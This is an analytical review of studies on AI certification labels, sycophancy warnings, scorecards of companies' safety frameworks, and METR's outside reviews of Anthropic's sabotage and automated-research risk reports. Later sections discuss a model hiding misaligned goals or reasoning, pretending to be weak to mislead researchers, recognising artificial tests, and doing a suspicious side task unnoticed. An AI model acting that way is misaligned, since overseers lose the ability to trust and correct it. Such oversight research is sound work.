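*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023) combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people chosen to match the Swiss census. The scenarios ranged from low stakes, such as recommending music, to high stakes, such as diagnosing an illness or approving a loan. A label raised both trust and willingness to use the AI, and people wanted a label more when the stakes were high.

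The interviews also showed that a label eased people's worries about privacy and data protection much more than their worries about how well the model performed. That is a sensible reaction, since most certificates now on sale give little information about a product's error rate.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments and found broadly the same. A simple "trustworthy AI" label raised people's trust in a system and their stated intention to use it. A label that also listed the principles behind the certificate did more. The effect held for high and low stakes alike, and it worked mainly through what psychologists call cognitive trust, a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, and less through any warm feeling towards it.

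In the third experiment, which adds to the laboratory game, people who had seen a labelled AI system trusted an unlabelled one less. Readers may not be suspicious when a company discloses nothing, but they can become suspicious once a competitor discloses something. This fits Stahl and Strausz's argument that paid certification can inform buyers even about sellers who have no certificate. It also means that a competitor's label can hurt a good product whose maker has not paid for one.

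These results are a weaker guide to purchases than they seem. The first of the three experiments recruited 128 people through social media and direct messages. Their average age was under 28, about two thirds lived in Germany, and nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree. Another 38 people failed a simple attention check. More importantly, the researchers measured what people said they intended to do. Nobody had to spend money or choose between two products at different prices.

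An experiment closer to a real choice found almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an online bank's adviser. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second got the same AI with a certificate from TÜV, the German inspection body best known for checking cars, and a third got it with a mathematical proof that its results took account of the client's preferences. A fourth group got a certified human adviser.

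In principle, the proof was much stronger evidence than the certificate, because formal verification covers every possible input, while a test covers only a sample. But a proof applies only to the property that the mathematicians wrote down, so an AI adviser proven never to recommend risky portfolios to cautious clients could still choose bad investments.

| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
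|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof made a statistically significant difference to trust or to the sum invested. The higher median for the verified adviser suggests an effect, but a test suited to such unevenly distributed data also found no significant difference among the three AI groups. A small effect could still exist. Given the spread of the investments, the true effect of verification, compared with giving no information, could plausibly be anywhere from about €3,000 less invested to about €12,000 more.

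The proof did increase people's sense that they understood the adviser, even though they had learned nothing about how it invested. Tausch and colleagues then told everyone how the investment had gone, reporting at random either a gain of 10% a year or a loss of 3%. This news affected trust much more than the certificate or the proof had.

The wording may explain why the label worked in de Almeida and colleagues' study but not in the robo-adviser study. Participants in the robo-adviser study read that TÜV had checked the adviser's standards and processes, but that this did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. That description is accurate for most management certificates. If a disclaimer like this is enough to remove a label's effect, some of the effect in other studies may have come from people reading too much into the label. This remains a guess because the studies differ in so many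 other ways.

Another explanation, which Tausch and colleagues take from earlier research, is that a label helps only when trust in the product starts below a certain level. If so, a well-known bank or AI developer might gain less from a certificate than a startup would.

### Warnings

Risk assessments contain warnings as well as reassurance, so it matters whether people act on the warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real dilemma from their own lives with an AI designed to be sycophantic, which meant it tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Participants saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also explained how sycophancy could affect them.

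The plain notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings about sycophancy lowered trust, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. At the top of that range, the average person who saw a warning trusted the AI about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of those who saw none. People who saw a warning also rated the AI as less objective and said they were less likely to use it again. But the warnings had only a limited effect on how much the AI's advice swayed them.

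This is the most relevant of the AI experiments to system cards, because the participants had live conversations about something that mattered to them and the label described a specific, real defect. It suggests that a fault can do much the same harm even when a developer discloses it and readers believe the disclosure. But a short label above a chat window is very different from a document that a buyer studies before signing a contract, and a buyer can respond to a warning in ways a chat user cannot, such as restricting what staff use the product for.

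### What people say they want

In surveys, people say certification matters a great deal to them. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Todd and Seay in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called professional designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. They also cite 2024 research by Wischnewski and others, which found that people considered a formal verification seal more important for AI than seals for transparency or training data. Yet when participants had an imaginary €100,000 to invest, neither seal clearly changed how much they handed over.

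Several explanations could reconcile the Swiss survey with the robo-adviser experiment. It is easy to call certification very important in a survey, and few people would say that it isn't. People may also see a certificate as a minimum condition, so that they would be put off if it were missing but wouldn't trust a product more for having it. In that case, both studies could be right.

People also misread seals. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal with which accountants vouched for an online shop's business practices and security. Shoppers took the seal as a sign that the goods were better. A hospital manager would make the same error by concluding from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that an agent makes few mistakes.

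The participants in these experiments were members of the public, not professional buyers of AI. None of them had to choose a supplier for an employer, set an insurance premium or decide whether to open an investigation, and none saw a full system card or an auditor's report. The results therefore do not show whether a procurement team would pay more for a product with a thorough outside review, or notice that a review was missing.

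Professional buyers could be more or less careful than consumers. They have more time, can question the supplier and may lose their jobs over a bad purchase, which should make them more careful. But an organisation can require a certificate in its tender documents and never read what is behind it. The requirement would then limit which suppliers could bid, even if the certificate didn't increase anyone's trust in the product, and an experiment on trust would miss that effect.

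### What practitioners say

Interviews with people who work on AI are somewhat more relevant to professional buyers. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), practitioners had mixed preferences between self-certification by companies and third-party certification.

Kim and colleagues tried their January 2026 assurance prototype on two real systems. One was a document-tagging tool that a large private firm had already retired. The other was still in testing and was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, including three who used it in their work.

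The interviews revealed problems that a test of the software would probably have missed. A manager at the private firm said the project began because the business was keen to show it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the public agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected the people it was supposed to help but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, so some knowledge about early decisions was lost when the people who made them left.

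An auditor who arrives just before release may find that nobody can explain why the developer built the system as it did. Kim and colleagues conclude that a company that can afford only one outside review should probably get it early, when problems are cheaper to fix. An early review would help buyers only indirectly, because a review at the planning stage cannot show how the finished product performs.

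The pilots tested only half of the method, because the researchers did not collect the data, performance records or documentation needed to grade how well the systems turned out. Their grading scale has a category for this, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The interviews show that the questions can bring out useful complaints, but not that an assessor could verify a supplier's figures.

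The researchers then gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked what they thought. Three had worked in financial services, two were lawyers at a large automotive company and one ran a nonprofit. Most found the method comprehensive and easy to learn. They also said companies govern AI mostly by internal rules, which vary from one project to the next. One expert from finance hoped that a shared method would create "a mutual understanding of what good looks like". The nonprofit director thought it fitted general-purpose AI less well, which is a serious limitation for use on frontier models.

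One of the lawyers could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument for leaving internal teams in charge. Three of the experts thought companies would be more willing to accept third-party assurance if the process were specific to their industry. Two wanted assessors to stay in contact with the company afterwards, and the company to commit to fixing the problems they found.

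A sample of six people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts and referrals, cannot represent the profession. PwC, which sells assurance services, partly funded the research, so the study's finding that the world needs a standard third-party process calls for some caution. The lawyer's remark is more credible because it is inconvenient for that conclusion.

Kim and colleagues also worry that companies will go through assurance for show. They suggest that publishing the reports regularly might create enough commercial and reputational pressure to prevent this, and call for research on whether it does.

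## Studies comparing published safety documents

Regular publication can put pressure on companies only if someone reads the documents and compares them. Several groups of researchers now do this by scoring what AI developers publish against lists of criteria. They can judge from the published text how much a company discloses, how firmly it commits itself, and whether an outsider could check its test results, but not whether the company is telling the truth.

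### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the third and latest edition of a study by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 concern its use after release.

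The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. The researchers wrote reports on another six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time, whereas random scoring would have produced agreement a little over half the time. Companies then had a week to respond initially, and many went on to contest their scores in emails and meetings. These exchanges raised the average score from about 31 to 41.

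Final scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. Three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. No company disclosed how much its capability tests overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on.

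The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, but the three figures don't measure the same thing. Only nine of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged into 2025, and 55 were new. The researchers also made some of the others stricter, because companies had been earning points for descriptions too vague to be useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes transparency as having declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

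The way the researchers got their information also changed. In 2024, 14 companies submitted their own reports. In 2025, seven did, and they averaged about 54 points, not far below the 2024 average. The six that did not averaged about 25. Much of the apparent decline could therefore come from companies that stopped taking part or never did. Refusing to take part is a kind of secrecy, but it is different from withdrawing information that used to be public.

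Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports in both years and still lost 29 and 14 points, though the questions had become harder. Some large developers seem to have become less open, but the overall fall of 17 points is a poor measure of how much.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

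The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- how the company identifies risks;
- how it decides which risks are acceptable;
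- what it does to reduce them;
- who makes the decisions, and who checks them.

The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. They describe no stage for companies to reply, although they did rescore companies that updated their frameworks in the meantime.

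Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low, but the researchers took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they call the benchmark aspirational. A more useful comparison is with the 54% a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion, which is three times the median. The gap between that score and the median is widest for decision-making and oversight, at 75% against 20%.

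Scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Only Anthropic described in any detail a senior role dedicated to risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Frameworks also lost marks for phrases such as "may consider". This is reasonable, because a broken promise to pause is much easier for an outsider to prove than a failure to consider pausing.

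### Commitments that weakened

In July 2026, an NPR item on Iowa Public Radio, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The study was almost certainly the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index came out that month with the same finding.

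The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six subject areas. They also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI's average of 2.28, for example, was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

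The reviewers found that four companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments it made in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also retreated from its own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

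A company's promise to stop gives a buyer or regulator much less assurance if it depends on what competitors do. The company itself normally judges whether its rivals have done enough to trigger the condition, and if every framework has a similar clause, each company can cite the others as a reason to carry on. One argument for such conditions is that if one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence.

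This is among the firmest findings in these studies because anyone can check it by comparing two dated versions of a policy, without having to trust the company or the reviewers. Stelling and colleagues found a similar case at xAI. The company's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI then released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, released in August 2025, did not include specific thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that readers cannot easily tell whether a company is sensibly revising its policy or backing away from a commitment unless it publishes a list of changes and its reasons, as California now requires for material changes.

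The reviewers also found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A reader who sees in a system card that outsiders tested a model before release could easily assume that the testing came before any internal use.

### What a checkable test result contains

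*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies before drawing up its 28 criteria. The criteria cover only how clearly a developer reports a test, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

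A system card might contain this invented sentence:

> Our testing shows that the model provides only limited help with biological threats.

A reader can do nothing with it except believe it or not. A version that gave the main things STREAM asks for might read:

> We tested whether the model could help someone with basic biology training correct failed laboratory work. It answered 200 multiple-choice questions, one of which we reproduce in the appendix. We removed its training to refuse dangerous requests, gave it web search and a tool for running code, and used the best of three prompting methods. It got 62 questions right, or 31% (95% confidence interval: 25% to 37%). Twenty virologists with web access averaged 45% on the same questions. We decided before the test that we would not rule out a dangerous capability if the top of the interval reached 45%.

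This is five times as long as most readers would like, but each part lets them check something:

- **Threat model.** The test concerns one obstacle, correcting failed experiments. A reader can see that it leaves out others, such as obtaining materials.
- **Test items.** From a sample question, a biologist can judge whether the test requires skill or only memory.
- **Prompting and tools.** A low score means little if staff made a half-hearted attempt to get a high one, or if the model was simply refusing to answer.
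- **Human baseline.** Without the virologists' 45%, nobody could tell whether 31% was alarming.
- **Uncertainty.** With 200 questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 33 questions and a score near 50%, it would be about 17.
- **What would have changed the conclusion.** Because the company fixed its cut-off in advance, it cannot move it after seeing the result.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that body.

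In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed system cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. Two of the researchers scored most tests separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing their assessments.

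The study counted 23 criteria because some of STREAM's 28 apply only to certain kinds of test. Eight were fully met by at least one system card for at least one test, and another eight were met only in part. No card met the remaining seven, which include giving a sample question, describing the prompting in full, and stating what result would have overturned the conclusion. Half of the six items above were missing or incomplete in three of the best system cards of the time. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the study provides a baseline for developers' reporting but doesn't show whether the standard has changed it.

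Two of the omissions could have misled readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test, the experts had answered a harder version, so the comparison favors the model. In OpenAI's system card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer, but when the test's makers had them pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI had not ignored the harder method, which the makers recommended, because they published it only after the system card came out.

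### What the scores miss

| Study | What it scored | Rubric | Scorers | Companies' chance to reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 companies | 100 yes-or-no indicators | The research team, two for each indicator | Yes, after first scoring | 14 to 95 out of 100 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Four researchers | None described | 8% to 34% |
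| Reed and colleagues | 3 system cards | STREAM | The three researchers | Yes, before final scoring | No card met seven of 23 criteria |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 indicators without fixed weights | Seven outside experts | Survey before grading | F to C+ |

A company could score full marks on STREAM by reporting invented numbers for every item. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. A company with excellent procedures could also score poorly because it publishes little about them.

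Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks on practices that they think companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a good answer to companies that complain of being underrated, but a company can still be overrated if it doesn't follow its framework. xAI's framework, for example, committed it to sharing test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a system card. The researchers accept that outsiders cannot tell underrated companies from overrated ones without independent audits.

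By their own account, studies comparing published safety documents score whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company can earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit even if it then chooses an auditor who knows too little.

Every rubric also reflects what its creators consider important. In the transparency index, only ten of the 100 indicators cover risks and model mitigations. A company could fail all ten and still score 90 by meeting the others, which include disclosing its water use and organisation chart. IBM's score of 95 is therefore evidence of unusual openness, and a hospital should not read it as a safety rating.

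When grading companies, the Future of Life Institute counts whether they answered its own survey and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone who thinks such a ban is unwise would see no reason to mark a company down for declining to support it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members of the institute's panel share its strong concerns about advanced AI.

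Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights, which lets customers add the safety controls they need and outsiders examine the model. The point about outside examination is strong, because testing a model directly gives better evidence than reading a document about it. But a company that publishes weights isn't necessarily open about anything else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published the weights of their flagship models in the transparency index, and they averaged about 30 points. Publishing weights also doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

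The weights in the scoring formula can also change a ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%. If they had given measures to reduce risk double weight, Google DeepMind would have come out ahead. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues publish a quotation and their reasoning for each of their 780 judgements, so readers who disagree can substitute their own. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential.

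Companies can also write their frameworks to fit the scoring criteria. SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 then came third in SaferAI's ranking. The researchers disclose this help. But the ranking cannot show that G42 is safer than the nine companies below it, because a company that knows the criteria can write a framework that meets them without changing its practices.

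This pressure sometimes produces useful information. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their model weights found that 11 had published nothing about how they did so. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed their security measures, some of them in response to requests made for the index. There is less evidence that scoring changes what companies do. Max Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he chairs the institute and so is not a neutral source.

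Researchers can make scores harder to game by changing the questions, as the transparency index did, but then they lose the ability to compare one year with the next. SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that it can track changes over time, which also gives companies longer to learn what earns marks. It updated its ratings in July 2026, so the December 2025 scores are now mainly a baseline. (They cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for instance.)

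Nobody appears to have published a systematic review of the reports that companies file under SB 53. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of that law and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but only as background. Reviewers could avoid many of the arguments about rubrics by checking whether each company published what the law and its own framework require. Two reviewers with very different views about AI risk could agree on that, and California's attorney general could act on a clear omission.

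## Outside reviews of company risk reports

A scorer can check whether a company has published an argument about risk, but judging whether the argument holds requires going through it claim by claim, preferably with the evidence behind it. Outside bodies have done this publicly only a few times. METR has done it repeatedly for Anthropic, and in 2026 a team from a British university and two AI risk organisations did it for Google DeepMind.

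### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on sabotage, as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR. The company argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in a way that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It listed nine routes by which this might happen, such as a model tampering with safety research, and argued that each added little risk. It also made three claims that bore on all nine:

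1. Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
2. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the evidence the evaluators had: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and interviews with key employees. The evaluators also had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions their assessment relied on, and they asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Asking this takes almost no effort, and if a company answers falsely, an employee could expose that specific lie.

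The evaluators rated each claim separately on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether they agreed, so they could accept a conclusion while faulting the argument for it. They agreed that the risk was low. Their main objection was to the second claim, because a model might act on a bad motive without writing it out, and reading its written reasoning would then not reveal the motive. They thought this was unlikely in Opus 4 and did not think it created much risk.

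The evaluators also rejected some of the supporting evidence. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign of limited ability, but a capable model can still be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since staff would then give it less to do. The evaluators replied that such a model might do so to mislead researchers about the trend and wait for a better opportunity.

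Anthropic revised the report in response. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. The company also added a description of evidence it had shown the evaluators but not published, including an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4.

Readers therefore got a better report than Anthropic had written by itself. This helps anyone who relies on the report but makes the company's unaided work harder to judge. METR dealt with this in its next two reviews by publishing one review of the report as METR first received it and another of the corrected version, and recommending the first to readers.

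### Claude Opus 4.6 and the tests it might recognise

Anthropic gave the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, very low but not negligible. Its report now listed eight routes to catastrophe and made four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 3 March version of that report. METR's evaluators read the unredacted version, along with a draft of the internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

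The reviewers agreed with the overall rating and with three of the four general claims. They marked themselves "uncertain" about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. One of the claims they accepted was that the tests had found no evidence of such goals, but that finding is less reassuring if the model could have hidden them.

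Many of the tests used invented scenarios. Anthropic generated new ones for each run, but the evaluators still expected the model to detect that they were artificial, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. The evaluators also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it might have missed something worse.

The reviewers' other major objection was that the report contained little evidence about what Opus 4.6 could not do. Its main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's staff, and the reviewers did not expect the survey to reliably catch dangerous abilities as they emerged. Anthropic had also argued that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at other AI developers. The reviewers pointed out that this argument depended on an unstated assumption that no other major developer used Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

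The evaluators settled some issues through private correspondence with Anthropic. Anthropic had run an automated scan of its training tasks to check whether they rewarded power-seeking. It told the evaluators that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had looked over those by hand. After learning this and other details, the evaluators downgraded a significant issue to a minor one.

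Anthropic also told the evaluators that flaws in one experiment had probably inflated the model's score. The experiment tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Readers of the public report could not have known about the flaws. The disclosure made the evaluators slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

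### A survey of sixteen people

In May, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and was not close to doing so. The company used AI research, the field it knows best, as an early proxy for other sciences. It reasoned that a model that could not fully automate research posed very little risk in this area.

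Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities, so the first step of the argument relied mainly on the staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the survey in detail because Anthropic had supplied the questions and explained how it followed up on the answers.

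Sixteen people replied to the survey. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five people initially chose an answer above the lowest option. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

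The evaluators found several faults in this:

- **Granularity.** The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen had privately put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as sixteen people who thought it was one in a thousand.
- **Framing.** The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and its first line said that Anthropic would use the answers to rule that level in or out. The key question sat in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Staff could easily tell which answer the company was hoping for.
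- **Follow-up.** Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk. The evaluators had no reason to think it had pressed them hard, but they saw only summaries of the conversations.
- **Sample.** Suppose the sixteen had been a random sample of staff and had all said no without prompting. As many as 17% of staff could still have disagreed, because the chance of sixteen such people all saying no is 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%.
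- **Judgement.** METR had run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, and these had made it doubt that people can judge such effects on their own work.

The evaluators rated the small sample a minor issue and the coarse answers a significant one, and that ranking seems right. Asking 160 people would have reduced the uncertainty about what staff thought, but each answer could still have meant anything from 0% to just under 50%.

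Correspondence showed that one of the five participants never answered the question directly. Anthropic had counted that person with the others because they were "clearly answering something different". The evaluators wrote that an accurate summary would have said that one participant did not answer and fifteen put the chance below one half after follow-up. They rated this a significant issue in their original review but dropped it from the updated one because they expected Anthropic to correct the text and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements.

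The two corrections made the report's account of the survey more accurate but did not make the survey better evidence. The objections to the rest of the argument also remained. Anthropic had given no argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields, though the evaluators thought it probably was one. It also had not addressed the possibility that research could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed every experiment, while people chose only the direction.

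### Why a right conclusion was not enough

METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and the model's record in public use, so it is unclear what harm, if any, the weak argument did.

This survey would probably have produced much the same result for a dangerous model, so it is weak evidence that this model is safe. A company that treats the result as a success may use the same method on its next model, which could be dangerous.

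The outside evidence that supported the conclusion is also not always available. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than its best public one. The public will never have months of experience with such a model, so readers will have only the company's argument and perhaps a review of it.

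Anthropic's belief was better supported than its report suggested. The company sent the evaluators evidence it had not published: an analysis of how staff used the model, scores on a combined index of benchmarks, and examples of the model's mistakes. The evaluators counted these as meaningful evidence of lower risk, but they still needed outside evidence to agree with the company, and other readers had only the report.

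METR recommended that future surveys offer an option such as "<1% chance" or let respondents write in any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning, such as how quickly the company's training methods were becoming more efficient.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic reported signs that its models were speeding up its own research. METR reviewed two sections of the new risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues published a short review of the misalignment section in October and made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback. The evaluators had far more to work with for the section on automated research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on that assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as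 Fast* (2026). They also read a private version of the risk report, which they could compare with the public one.

In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The evaluators calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

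The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own policy sets the threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" only if its models' overall capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI, not to more computing power or other inputs. "Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore meant that Anthropic had not reached a threshold it had set for itself.

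The public sentence honestly reflected Anthropic's best guess, which was below two. But a reader would reasonably have taken it to mean that the company knew the figure was below two, when the private report said it might well be above. If the summer figure was about as uncertain as the one METR later calculated for October, a central estimate of 1.97 would leave almost an even chance that the true figure was above two. That chance would be somewhat lower given the company's view that its estimate was probably too high.

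METR judged that the risk was low and that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is supposed to give warning before the risk becomes high. But a company gives readers less warning if it words its report as though its models had not yet crossed the threshold.

### How METR reached its own figure

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. The evaluators compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. They included models that Anthropic had never released and dated each one from the day most employees could use it.

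Since October 2025, the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models, and not the internal ones, could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark questions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about as well. The evaluators got 1.4 when they calculated the index using models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

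The result also depends on which earlier rate of progress is used for comparison. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. But if those earlier months were unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was closer to 12 points a year, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, not an average one, so METR's ratio could overstate how close the company was to the threshold.

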